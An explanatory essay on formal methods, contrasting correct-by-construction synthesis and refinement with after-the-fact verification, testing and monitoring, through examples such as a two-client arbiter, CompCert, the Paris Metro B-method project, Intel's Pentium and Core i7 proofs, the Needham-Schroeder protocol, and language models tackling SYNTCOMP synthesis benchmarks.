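# Safe by construction or verified afterwards: what hardware, avionics and protocols teach about learned models

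## What is the difference between building a system to be safe and checking it afterwards?

Formal methods use mathematics to establish how a computer system will behave. They start from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do and what it may assume about its surroundings. Engineers can derive the system from the specification, so that the system is correct when they finish it, or they can build it by any means and then prove or test that it meets the specification. As a third safeguard, they can monitor the system while it runs.

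Five methods do most of this work:

| Method | What happens | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A tool generates the system from the specification | Before the system exists |
| Refinement | Designers turn an abstract description into a program in stages and prove that each stage respects the one before | During design and programming |
| Verification | People or tools prove that a given system meets its specification in every case the specification covers | Once a design or program exists, normally before use |
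| Testing | Engineers run the system on selected inputs and judge the results | Once there is something to run, and again after changes |
| Runtime monitoring | A separate component watches the system and raises an alarm or intervenes | In operation |

Synthesis and refinement are both called "correct by construction". *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of some 30 proved systems in use, notes that the software industry mostly uses "verification" to mean testing. Researchers reserve the word for mathematical proof, which is the more useful sense when proof and testing must be distinguished.

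### An arbiter and its specification

An arbiter is a circuit or program that shares one resource, for instance a memory bus, between several clients. A client that wants the resource raises a request signal and waits until the arbiter answers with a grant signal. For two clients, *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things develop over time. With r for request and g for grant, it has three lines:

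□(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂)

□(r₁ → ◇g₁)

□(r₂ → ◇g₂)

The box means "at every moment", and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". The first line forbids granting both clients at once. The other two require that every request is eventually granted.

The arbiter's environment is everything outside it that it cannot control, which here means the two clients. Specifications usually contain assumptions about the environment, and a sensible one here is that a client keeps its request signal raised until it gets a grant. Each grant lasts one step. If clients could instead hold the resource for as long as they liked, the specification would also have to assume that every client eventually gives it back, because no arbiter can serve client 2 while client 1 holds the resource forever.

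### Deriving an arbiter

A verification tool takes a specification and an implementation and returns "correct" or "incorrect". A synthesis tool takes only the specification and returns an implementation, or "unrealizable" if none can exist. Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* gives an example of an unrealizable specification for a coffee machine. The machine must brew for two cycles after someone presses start and then produce coffee, and it must stop immediately and permanently when someone presses off. If a user presses start and then presses off before the coffee is ready, the machine cannot meet both requirements.

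The arbiter's specification is realizable, and tools find a solution by treating the task as a game against the clients. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a possible result for these same three formulas, an arbiter that gives client 1 priority even though nobody asked for that. An arbiter that ignores the request signals and grants 1, 2, 1, 2 without end also satisfies all three formulas, although few people would want one. The paper calls a specification complete if every implementation that satisfies it is correct in the user's judgment, and it says that reaching such a specification takes several rounds. Synthesis removes mistakes made in going from the specification to the system, but not mistakes made in turning the user's wishes into a specification.

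In refinement, a designer develops the arbiter by hand. The designer might start with a description that requires only that the arbiter serve at most one waiting client in each step and leave no client waiting forever. The next version adds one bit of memory to record which client was served last. When both clients ask, the arbiter serves the one it didn't serve last. The designer then proves that the first version allows everything the second can do, and goes on to gates or program code.

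Huang and colleagues explain the B method, a refinement method with its own proof tools. Their example is another arbitration problem, a stretch of road under repair that cars can use in only one direction at a time. The first model has counters for waiting cars and cars on the road, and rules that must always hold, such as an upper limit on the number of cars. A later model adds traffic lights and a rule that the west light is red whenever the east light is green. At every stage the designers prove that no event can break any of the rules, old or new.

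### Checking a faulty one

Now suppose an engineer skips all this and writes an arbiter that grants client 1's request whenever there is one, and otherwise grants client 2's request if there is one.

One way to verify the arbiter is model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. This arbiter has no memory, so the tool only has to check four combinations of request signals. None of them leads to two grants, which proves the first line of the specification. For the third line, the tool searches for an endless run in which client 2 requests access and never gets a grant, and it finds one. Client 1 makes a new request as soon as it gets a grant, so both request signals are on at every step and client 1 gets every grant. The tool returns this loop as a counterexample.

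The verdict depends on the environment assumption. If the specification also assumed that client 1 pauses for at least a step from time to time, the same arbiter would pass, because client 2 would get its turn during one of the pauses. Analyzing the arbiter cannot show whether that assumption is reasonable, because that depends on the clients.

The lines of the specification are of two kinds. "Never both at once" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. "Every request eventually gets its grant" is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P. P is a liveness property if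 every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

If the arbiter grants both clients at step 40, it violates the specification at that step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But however long client 2 has been waiting, even 40 million steps, a grant in the next step would still satisfy the specification.

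Proofs of safety and liveness also work differently. To prove a safety property, one shows that each step preserves some condition, as the road designers do. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that goes down and cannot go down forever. In the arbiter with one bit of memory, that quantity is the number of steps client 2 may still have to wait, which is never more than one.

Testing can miss a violation of an "eventually" property, and it cannot prove one. Suppose a tester has client 1 ask at random in half of all steps. With the faulty arbiter, client 2 then waits 20 steps or more only about once in a million requests, so the log looks normal. If client 1 instead asks in every step, the tester sees client 2 go a million steps without a grant. This strongly suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because the grant could still have come after the run stopped. A single double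 grant does prove that the arbiter violates the safety property, but a passed test proves neither property.

A runtime monitor has the same limitation, because it observes only a finite beginning of a run and so can never detect a violation of "eventually". It can detect double grants with little more than a gate connected to the two grant wires, but to prevent them it must sit between the arbiter and the clients and hold one grant back. For "eventually", engineers can set a deadline instead. "Within ten steps" is a safety property, since a monitor can observe that the deadline has passed, and an arbiter that always meets the deadline also satisfies "eventually". However, somebody has to choose the number, and the arbiter must now satisfy a stricter requirement. Huang and colleagues add the practical point that a monitor can miss faults in any run it does not observe.

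### What a proof takes for granted

A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. A tool that followed an arbiter for 100 steps and then reported "proved" would be unsound, because a faulty counter might produce the first double grant at step 101. No tool can decide the correctness of every program in finite time, so a sound tool will reach no verdict on some correct programs. Tools that work on a simplified model also raise false alarms. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model records only whether each whole number is zero. It can't distinguish 1 from 2, so the tool reports that the two might be equal. The engineer then has to refine the model and try again.

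Even a sound proof depends on things it does not prove, which together form the trusted base. For the arbiter, these include the three formulas, the assumption about the clients, the model checker, the software that turns the design into gates, and the gates themselves.

CompCert shows how long such a list can get. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, for the programming language C, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. Users have still found bugs in it, some of which could have produced wrong code without warning. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the possible causes, which range from the mathematical models of C and the processor to the way CompCert calls unproved code. The proof checker, Coq (since renamed Rocq),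 is also on the list, with about one critical bug a year. One of these bugs allowed a contradiction, and hence anything, to be proved using a data type with more than 255 variants. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that anyone would trigger such a bug by accident in a way that lets a wrong compiler through.

Most proved software has a larger trusted base than this. HACL*, a proved cryptographic library, can be compiled with CompCert. According to Huang and colleagues, everything else it depends on is unproved, including its verifier, its C code extractor and the Linux operating system underneath.

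### Why the two approaches overlap

The mathematics used in both approaches began as a way to check programs. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing. Turing suggested that the programmer write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that a checker could examine them one at a time, much as column totals help in checking a long addition. To show that the program ends, the programmer would name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea in 1967 and attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart. Two years later, Tony Hoare turned it into rules for program text. His notation P{Q}R means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R is true when Q finishes.

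In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Edsger Dijkstra criticised the habit of proving a finished program correct "a posteriori", and instead derived a program from its requirements. In his example, two processes share a buffer. One adds portions, the other removes them, and the number of portions must never fall below zero. Only removing a portion from an empty buffer would break this rule, so analysing the requirement shows the one place where the program has to make a process wait. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent. He argued that proving a program correct after writing it would only add to the programmer's burden, and that program and proof should therefore grow together.

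Anyone who follows this advice verifies continuously, in small steps. The B method works this way, which is why "correct by construction" so often describes a long series of proofs, most of them done by machine.

Checking a system afterwards can also produce a proof. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman complained that every change to a proved compiler, however minor, requires a new proof, so eventually nobody dares to improve it. They proposed leaving the compiler unproved and checking each of its translations instead. After every run, an analyser compares the source program with the output and produces either a proof that the output correctly implements the source or a counterexample. A second, very simple program then checks the proof.

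The analyser and checker could contain mistakes. But *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that an unproved compiler combined with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. The drawback is that the compiler sometimes stops with an error message and produces no code. CompCert uses this approach in places. Its register allocator, which chooses the values to keep in the processor's registers, has no proof, but a proved validator checks its output, as *DeCompCert* (2026) describes.

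The nuclear supplier Framatome uses both approaches in one toolchain for reactor protection software. Engineers draw diagrams of function blocks, and an unproved generator turns them into C code. An independent program then compares the code with the diagram, block by block and connection by connection. Many orders of the blocks are equally good, so for order it checks only that no block runs before the blocks that feed it. This checker must not share source code with the generator, because one hidden fault could then affect both. CompCert translates the code only if the check succeeds. Berard and Kreckel (2026) report in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* that, in a version of the compiler, they also replaced the unproved step that expands memory-copy instructions with a proved one. The generated code needed faster copying, and the replacement also made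 the trusted base smaller.

The same arrangement would work for the arbiter, however unreliable the synthesis tool is, as long as a sound model checker examines every arbiter the tool produces.

### Neural networks in brief

In all these examples, people or tools wrote down rules that a machine then follows. A neural network is a learned model: its behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has fitted to data. The network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds them up together with a further number, the bias, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. Urban, in *Formal Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, writes this as

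x = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. The whole network is many such steps in a row, and mathematically it is an ordinary function. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes an image classifier, for instance, as taking the pixel values of a picture and returning one of a fixed list of labels.

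The weights come from training. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error between its outputs and the desired ones, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times. Nobody chooses the individual weights, which is the main reason training differs from programming.

The next step depends considerably on the network's size. A small control network might take five measurements, such as the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft, pass them through two layers of 50 neurons and score five possible manoeuvres. It has 3,105 weights and biases. Its inputs have units and known ranges, so an engineer can write a specification for it like the arbiter's, such as that it must never recommend flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead.

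A frontier language model also consists of layers and weights, but it can have hundreds of billions of weights or more. It takes in text, and often images, and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it and starts again. The input can be anything a person might type. When the model works as an agent, other programs run its output as commands, and its environment may include a company's files or the open internet.

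## How can a correct system be derived from its specification, and how far has that gone?

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that constructs a circuit from a logical description of its behaviour. The circuit receives an endless stream of inputs and must respond to each one before the next arrives. The procedure should produce a circuit that meets the description for every possible input stream, or report that no such circuit exists. Computer scientists call a system that keeps responding to its surroundings a reactive system, and Church's task reactive synthesis.

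Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969. As Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, they treated it as a game between the environment, which chooses the inputs, and the system, which chooses the outputs. The players take turns forever, and the system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A winning strategy for the system is a rule for choosing outputs that wins whatever the environment does, so it is the design Church was looking for. Büchi and Landweber showed that an algorithm can always determine which player has a winning strategy. If the system has one, the specification is called realizable. They also showed that the system then has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, so engineers can build it as a circuit.

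### Solving the arbiter

The two-client arbiter must never grant both clients at once and must eventually grant every request. To turn this into a game, a tool needs positions that record everything about the past that still matters, which here is only which clients are waiting. This gives four ordinary positions: nobody, client 1, client 2, or both. The game enters a fifth position, "fault", after a double grant and can never leave it. In each round the clients raise their requests, the arbiter replies, and a grant takes a client off the waiting list. The arbiter wins if the game never enters "fault" and each client is off the waiting list infinitely often.

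Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, solves a similar arbiter game by working backwards with a single operation. For any set X of positions, let

Pre(X) = the positions from which, whatever the clients do, the arbiter has a reply that leads into X

To find out where the arbiter can avoid the fault forever, the tool starts with all the safe positions and keeps discarding those from which the clients could force a way out:

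X₀ = safe positions, Xₖ₊₁ = X₀ ∩ Pre(Xₖ)

In this game it discards nothing, because the arbiter can always hold back a grant. To find out where the arbiter can force a goal, the tool starts with the goal and adds positions:

Y₀ = goal, Yₖ₊₁ = Yₖ ∪ Pre(Yₖ)

If the goal is "client 1 is not waiting", Y₀ contains the positions "nobody" and "client 2". One step adds the other two, because the arbiter can grant client 1's request no matter which new requests arrive. The calculation for client 2 is the same.

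The arbiter has to reach both goals again and again, however, and if both clients ask in every round, somebody is always left waiting. The tool therefore demands that the arbiter reach client 1's goal in a position from which it can go on to reach client 2's goal, and the other way round. It discards positions where this fails and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. All four positions survive, so the specification is realizable. Recording a suitable reply for each case gives a strategy:

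| Still waiting from earlier | New requests | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None |
| Nobody | Client 1, or both | Client 1 |
| Nobody | Client 2 only | Client 2 |
| Client 1 | Any | Client 1 |
| Client 2 | Any | Client 2 |

Each round leaves at most one client waiting, so the position "both" never occurs, and no client waits more than one extra round. The circuit can be smaller than the table suggests, because a client keeps its request signal on until it gets a grant. The arbiter can therefore treat a waiting client 1 like a new request from client 1, and it needs only one bit to store whether client 2 is waiting.

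### Specifications that no system can meet

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives a specification that requires a grant exactly when a request came one step earlier. A system can meet it by remembering one bit. Pnueli's example instead requires a grant exactly when a request is still to come. Many sequences of requests and grants satisfy this formula, but a system would have to know future requests to satisfy it every time. The client can always make the system fail by sending a request only if the system gives no grant. This is a winning strategy for the environment, and tools such as SemML can return it to explain why the specification is unrealizable.

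According to Pnueli, Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson both concluded around 1981 that a specification is realizable if at least one sequence satisfies it. The systems they derived worked only if the environment cooperated. Later in the decade, Roni Rosner argued that a system should meet its specification in every environment, including hostile ones.

Pnueli also leaves out the assumption that clients eventually release the resource. When the tool solves the game for client 1 alone, it finds a strategy that never grants client 2 anything. When it takes both clients into account, it finds no strategy. An engineer with only a verification tool would see one design fail after another and might keep looking for a better one. Solving the game shows that every design must fail. Pnueli therefore recommended synthesis for analysing specifications, even to engineers who intend to write the design themselves.

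### What synthesis costs

Church's problem was originally stated in a logic for which the time needed to translate a formula into a game grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Larry Stockmeyer wrote in his 1974 thesis that any attempt to find an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed". Temporal logic, in which the arbiter's specification is written, made the problem easier, but Amir Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that the time needed is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

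The two exponentials have different causes. The tool first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a sequence step by step and accepts or rejects it. For a formula of length n, the automaton can have about 2ⁿ states. It may also have several possible next states for the same input, whereas a game needs a single position after each round. Removing this ambiguity can cause a second exponential increase. For n = 5, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about four billion, and for n = 10 it has more than 300 digits. This is the worst case, but no algorithm can avoid such growth for all specifications. Model checking the same formulas is much easier, since the memory it needs grows only polynomially. Pnueli wrote that the 1989 result "discouraged further research on the subject for a long time".

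Synthesis is even harder for systems with several parts. Pnueli and Rosner also showed that no algorithm can solve the synthesis problem for two independent processes that each see inputs the other does not. Finkbeiner describes later work that found which arrangements of processes, such as pipelines, keep the problem solvable. In many network protocols, each participant must act without knowing what the others have seen, which is the same difficulty that makes the general problem unsolvable.

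Researchers have made synthesis practical mainly by restricting it. In bounded synthesis, a tool looks only for systems with at most a given number of states, and raises the limit if it finds none. This often works because realizable specifications tend to have small solutions, even though the theoretical bound is enormous. Another restriction concerns the specification. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of temporal logic whose recurring goals have the form

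(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

The box and diamond together mean "again and again, forever". If the environment keeps making each p true, the system must keep making each q true. A GR(1) specification can also fix the starting state and restrict which steps are allowed. "Every request eventually gets its grant" does not fit this form directly, so the engineer adds a variable that is true while a request is unanswered and requires the variable to be false again and again. The waiting list in the arbiter game also keeps track of unanswered requests.

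Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar could solve these games in time cubic in the number of states. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012) calculated that the number of steps grows with the square of the number of states, counting an operation on a whole set of states as one step. Large systems still take a lot of computation under either result, because the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no signal, reaching about a million with twenty signals.

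### The AMBA bus arbiter

The best-known test of GR(1) was an industrial version of the arbiter. AMBA is an open standard for connecting the parts of a chip. Its high-performance bus, AHB, links up to 16 masters, which start data transfers, with up to 16 slaves, which respond. An arbiter decides which master may use the bus. In 2007 Roderick Bloem and others wrote a specification for it with four assumptions and eleven guarantees, and a tool generated arbiters for up to three masters. According to Finkbeiner, later work produced arbiters for all 16 masters.

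The circuits were correct with respect to the specification, but much larger than an arbiter written by hand, and their size rose steeply with the number of masters. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from formal specification*, a later case study, found that this was partly because the specification lacked some important assumptions. With these added, the tool needed less time and produced circuits with fewer gates. When an assumption is missing, the tool has to add logic for situations that never arise, which makes the circuit larger. Bloem and colleagues describe the arbiter as a realistic industrial specification "of modest size".

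### What the tools can solve today

Since 2014 an annual competition, SYNTCOMP, has compared synthesis tools on a shared collection of specifications. Each tool has an hour per specification, and the organisers run a model checker on the resulting circuits. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, report that the winner in the main temporal-logic category solved between 90 and 98 percent of the specifications in each year from 2018 to 2021. Most of these specifications are small. In 2021 the median one had four input signals and three output signals, and the largest had 70 and 64. The percentages are also a poor measure of progress, because the organisers generate larger versions of a problem once several tools can solve it too easily.

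In 2025, the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of the 1,586 specifications (82 percent), and SemML solved 1,295. SemML saves time by building only part of the game and checking whether that part is enough to decide who wins. A machine-learning model suggests which part to build next. A bad suggestion slows SemML down but cannot make the result wrong, because SemML still has to solve the game. Křetínský and colleagues report that the 2026 version of SemML solves significantly more of the 2025 specifications than ltlsynt does.

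Language models can now compete with these tools by guessing a solution, which a model checker then tests. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realizable SYNTCOMP specifications, with a moderate reasoning budget. It produced 229 designs that passed the model checker, while ltlsynt found 396 solutions. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues solved a much larger share with a newer model, GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting. For each of the 1,586 specifications, they asked it for a circuit description or, if it judged the specification unrealizable, for a strategy by which the environment wins. If the model checker found a counterexample, GPT-5.5 received it and tried again. It solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467, or 92 percent, after up to two repairs. With reasoning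 switched off, it solved only 123.

The model checker's proof makes a circuit as trustworthy as a synthesised one, but the checker does not always finish. In the experiments by Egolf and colleagues, it ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 solutions. Solving the game still guarantees that those solutions are correct, provided that ltlsynt itself has no fault. The checker also ran out of time on 41 of GPT-5's designs, which counted as failures because there was no other evidence that they were correct.

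Schmitt and colleagues also asked for designs that work for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. GPT-5.5 produced acceptable designs for 35 of 57 specifications. But the model checker could examine them only for particular numbers of clients, so it proved them correct for those numbers and only tested the general design.

### Refinement on the Paris Metro

Refinement avoids the search that makes synthesis so expensive. Designers choose the algorithm and the data themselves, and a tool asks them to prove that each choice is sound. In the B method, the tool generates these proof tasks, known as proof obligations, from the text of the model. In the model of the one-way road, with n cars on the road and an upper limit of m, a car may enter only when n < m. The obligation for a car entering is

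n ≤ m and n < m together imply n + 1 ≤ m

An automatic prover proves this immediately. Large projects have many thousands of proof obligations, mostly small, and people have to guide the prover through those it cannot prove alone. The last refinement is so close to an ordinary program that a tool can translate it into a programming language.

*Météor* (Behm et al., 1999) describes how engineers at Matra Transport used the B method to develop the safety-critical software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. They wrote about 115,000 lines of B, which yielded 86,000 lines of Ada code, and discharged some 27,800 proof obligations. Testing after the proofs found no faults in the proved software. This result is impressive, but the proofs apply to the B models, so the requirements, the translator and the computers on the trains must still be trusted.

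Huang and colleagues also list the shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, whose software was developed with B and has 158,000 lines of code, with about 1.16 lines of specification for each. Such a project takes a lot of work, but the work grows roughly with the length of the program. If it grew with the number of states the program can reach, a project of this size would be infeasible.

### Generators that engineers can reuse

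An organisation can also put the effort into a code generator once and reuse it for many systems. SCADE is a commercial tool for control software whose uses include flight controls in Airbus aircraft. Engineers draw diagrams of blocks and state machines whose meaning is mathematically defined. In every cycle, the program reads its inputs, computes and sets its outputs. A code generator translates the diagrams into C. Aviation authorities accept this generator as a qualified tool, so a manufacturer does not have to check the generated code against the diagrams for each aircraft. Its qualification rests on a strictly controlled development process and extensive testing, not on a proof.

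CompCert, the proved C compiler, gives a stronger guarantee. For a compiler, the source program is the specification. CompCert translates it through a series of intermediate languages, and each step has its own proof. Together, these proofs show that the machine code does only what the source program allows, as long as the source program has a defined meaning. The compiler carries out this refinement automatically, and one set of proofs covers every program it compiles. Huang and colleagues put the compiler at 135,000 lines and the effort at six person-years.

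*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) provides the clearest evidence that the proofs make a difference. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, and every compiler they tested had produced wrong code without warning.

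Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time on CompCert alone. The faults they found lay outside the proofs. Some were in the front end, which reads the C text and had no proof at the time. Another came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on how large a number fits into a certain instruction, so CompCert generated an instruction that the assembler rejected. After the developers fixed these faults, Csmith could no longer make CompCert produce wrong code. Yang and colleagues found no faults in CompCert's optimising middle part, where all the other compilers had some. *Verifying distributed system implementations*, a research proposal, counts thousands of faults in ordinary compilers across this and later work. It also states that no such study ever made CompCert produce wrong code. That is true of the proved parts but too strong for the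 whole compiler, because the early front end did produce wrong code.

Six years of processor time is a severe test, though not a proof, and the same method kept finding faults in compilers with far more users and developers than CompCert.

### Why full synthesis stayed rare

Jacobs and colleagues state that industry has adopted model checking but not reactive synthesis. *Natural Synthesis* attributes the limited use of synthesis largely to the problem's reputation for complexity and the lack of tools that can handle designs of industrial size. Both have contributed, but specifications would still be hard to write even with faster tools.

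A verification tool is useful even with an incomplete specification. If an engineer writes an arbiter and proves only that it never grants both clients at once, the proof is still valuable because the engineer also designed the arbiter to serve them. A synthesis tool given only that property may return an arbiter that never grants anything. The AMBA case shows that even experienced researchers can leave out important assumptions about the environment. To rule out such failures, the engineer would have to specify so much that writing the design by hand may look easier.

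Refinement and reusable generators also need complete descriptions, but they make these easier to obtain. In the B method, the specification becomes more detailed over many stages, and designers discover gaps when a proof fails. Engineers who use SCADE draw diagrams that already specify how the system should calculate its outputs, so the generator doesn't have to fill in missing details. For CompCert, the programmer supplies the source program, which somebody would have to write anyway. All of these approaches need a field where requirements are stable and people agree on what the notation means, as in train control or the C language. Those conditions also make the approaches worthwhile, because the tools and proofs remain useful for decades.

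Synthesis has done best under similar conditions. Finkbeiner describes synthesised drivers for an Intel Ethernet controller and other devices, where two interfaces, one to the operating system and one to the hardware, define the task. In robotics, a user can draw a map and state goals such as searching every room, and a tool generates the controller. Pnueli saw a place for synthesis in small blocks whose speed and size are not critical, and that fairly describes most of what it has produced since.

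Language models weaken the objection that synthesis takes too much computation, as the SYNTCOMP results show, and they may also help with specifications. Schmitt and colleagues described 57 tasks in ordinary English and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for the circuits. It got 31 right, while the best conventional tools solved only 19 of the same tasks from the formal specifications. But the researchers could tell which circuits were right only because they already had a formal specification for every task. An engineer who starts from English alone has to write one, or let the model write it and then check that it matches what the engineer meant.

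## What has proof achieved in chips, protocols and software, and where have proved systems failed?

Industry has used verification far more widely than synthesis because verification is useful even when the specification is incomplete. It has used verification most for chips, because a fault in a finished chip is very expensive to correct.

### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely used several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. The results disagreed, and by October he had traced the error to the division circuit in Intel's new Pentium processor. When the processor divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, it got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

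The Pentium divided roughly as people do on paper, one digit of the quotient at a time. It looked up each digit in a table, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. Five entries in the table contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Intel calculated that these errors would make about one random division in nine billion come out wrong, which helps to explain why its tests had missed the fault. At first Intel replaced processors only for customers who could show that the fault affected their work. In December, after public protests, it offered everyone a replacement and set aside 475 million dollars for the cost.

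A proof could have found the fault. *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* (Bryant, 1996) showed that a technique from the 1980s could detect the wrong entries if it was applied to a single step of the division instead of the whole. After the Pentium affair, Intel began to verify its arithmetic circuits, first as a one-off research project on the Pentium Pro and then, starting with the Pentium 4, as part of product development (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*, 2009). By 2009, most processors Intel had launched in the previous ten years had proved circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions.

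### Simulating a circuit with symbols

An ordinary simulator calculates what a circuit does with one set of inputs at a time. An instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, a number with 49 digits. Simulation is also slow. According to Kaivola and colleagues, Intel's simulator ran the complete design of a Core i7 processor at two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation a large server farm did before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of a real chip's operation.

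In symbolic simulation, engineers feed the circuit variables instead of zeros and ones, and the tool works out a formula for each signal. Take the faulty arbiter that always gives client 1 priority. If a stands for client 1's request and b for client 2's, the tool gets

g₁ = a

g₂ = ¬a ∧ b

Both grants are on only if a ∧ ¬a ∧ b is true, which is impossible. A single run has covered all four combinations of requests. In the same way, a single run can cover all 2¹⁶⁰ inputs of an instruction.

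The formulas can become enormous. Intel's tool stores them as binary decision diagrams, in which formulas with the same meaning always have the same diagram. This makes it easy to compare a circuit's output with its specification, provided the diagrams fit into memory. To keep them small, the tool can replace a signal with X, for "unknown". If one input of an AND gate is 0, for example, the output is 0 even when the other input is X. A proof that succeeds with unknown signals is valid for every value they could have, but too many unknowns can make a proof fail.

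The diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, so the Intel engineers split multiplication and division into smaller steps and proved each one. Control logic needed a different method because its behaviour depends on what the circuit did earlier. The engineers had to find an invariant, a condition that is true once the circuit has started and that every clock cycle preserves. The invariant for the i7's execution cluster had about 800 parts.

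### Proof instead of testing in the Core i7

Intel relied on proofs instead of coverage-driven testing to validate the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of a processor core that does the calculations. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor breaks up a program's instructions. Intel usually validates such a cluster by coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until nearly all have occurred. They hope this will also hit most of the situations they didn't think of. For the i7's cluster, engineers still ran simulations early on to see whether its basic functions worked, as well as a moderate number of stress tests.

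The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at any one time. Kaivola and colleagues consider this comparable to the effort of a testing team, though slightly on the high side. The designers kept changing the circuit, so the verification team reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week. The proofs also relied on assumptions about the neighbouring clusters. The engineers turned each assumption into a small monitor that ran during simulations of the whole chip. A violation meant that a proof relied on a false assumption, and the engineers corrected many assumptions this way.

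Three faults in the execution cluster reached the first silicon, and Intel had to fix them before the chip was ready for production. No other cluster had so few. Two more faults got past the proofs, but tests of the whole chip caught them before manufacture. Of the five, three came from wrong specifications:

- One specification left open when a certain operation should signal an event, so a circuit that signalled it wrongly passed.
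- In another case the cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself led to the wrong error message.
- In the third case, the circuit and the specification both contained material from an earlier project, and both missed an intended change.

The other two faults were in logic that the team hadn't finished verifying. None of the five came from a mistake in the proof method.

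This is Intel's own account, and it omits how many faults the other clusters had. Execution units also suit symbolic simulation especially well, because data flows through them in one direction with little feedback. The result is good evidence that proof can replace most testing in such circuits, but weaker evidence for the rest of a processor.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof can look like a poor investment even when it works. If a team adds proofs to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the faults first, so the proofs seem to add little. The few remaining faults are obscure corner cases that only a thorough and costly proof effort will find. Intel saved money on testing only once it was willing to drop most of its tests.

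### Needham–Schroeder and the honest participant

Chip designers know what surrounds each circuit, while the designers of a cryptographic protocol have to assume that an attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter and replay every message. Even a protocol with only three messages can be very hard to get right.

The best-known case is a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Two parties, A and B, want to make sure of each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. A picks a secret random number n, and B picks another, m. If {…}ᴮ means "encrypted for B", the core of the protocol is

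A → B: {n, A}ᴮ

B → A: {n, m}ᴬ

A → B: {m}ᴮ

Only B can read n in the first message, so A knows that the reply comes from B. Only A can read m, so B seems to be just as certain about A. In 1989 Needham and two colleagues analysed the protocol using a logic designed for this purpose but missed its most serious flaw.

Gavin Lowe published an attack in 1995. It starts when A contacts E, a legitimate user who happens to be dishonest:

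A → E: {n, A}ᴱ

E → B: {n, A}ᴮ

B → E: {n, m}ᴬ

E → A: {n, m}ᴬ

A → E: {m}ᴱ

E → B: {m}ᴮ

E can't read B's reply and forwards it to A. A takes it for E's answer, decrypts it and sends m back to E. B ends up believing it shares two secrets with A alone, although E knows both. The earlier analysis had assumed that every participant is honest, and the attack violates that assumption.

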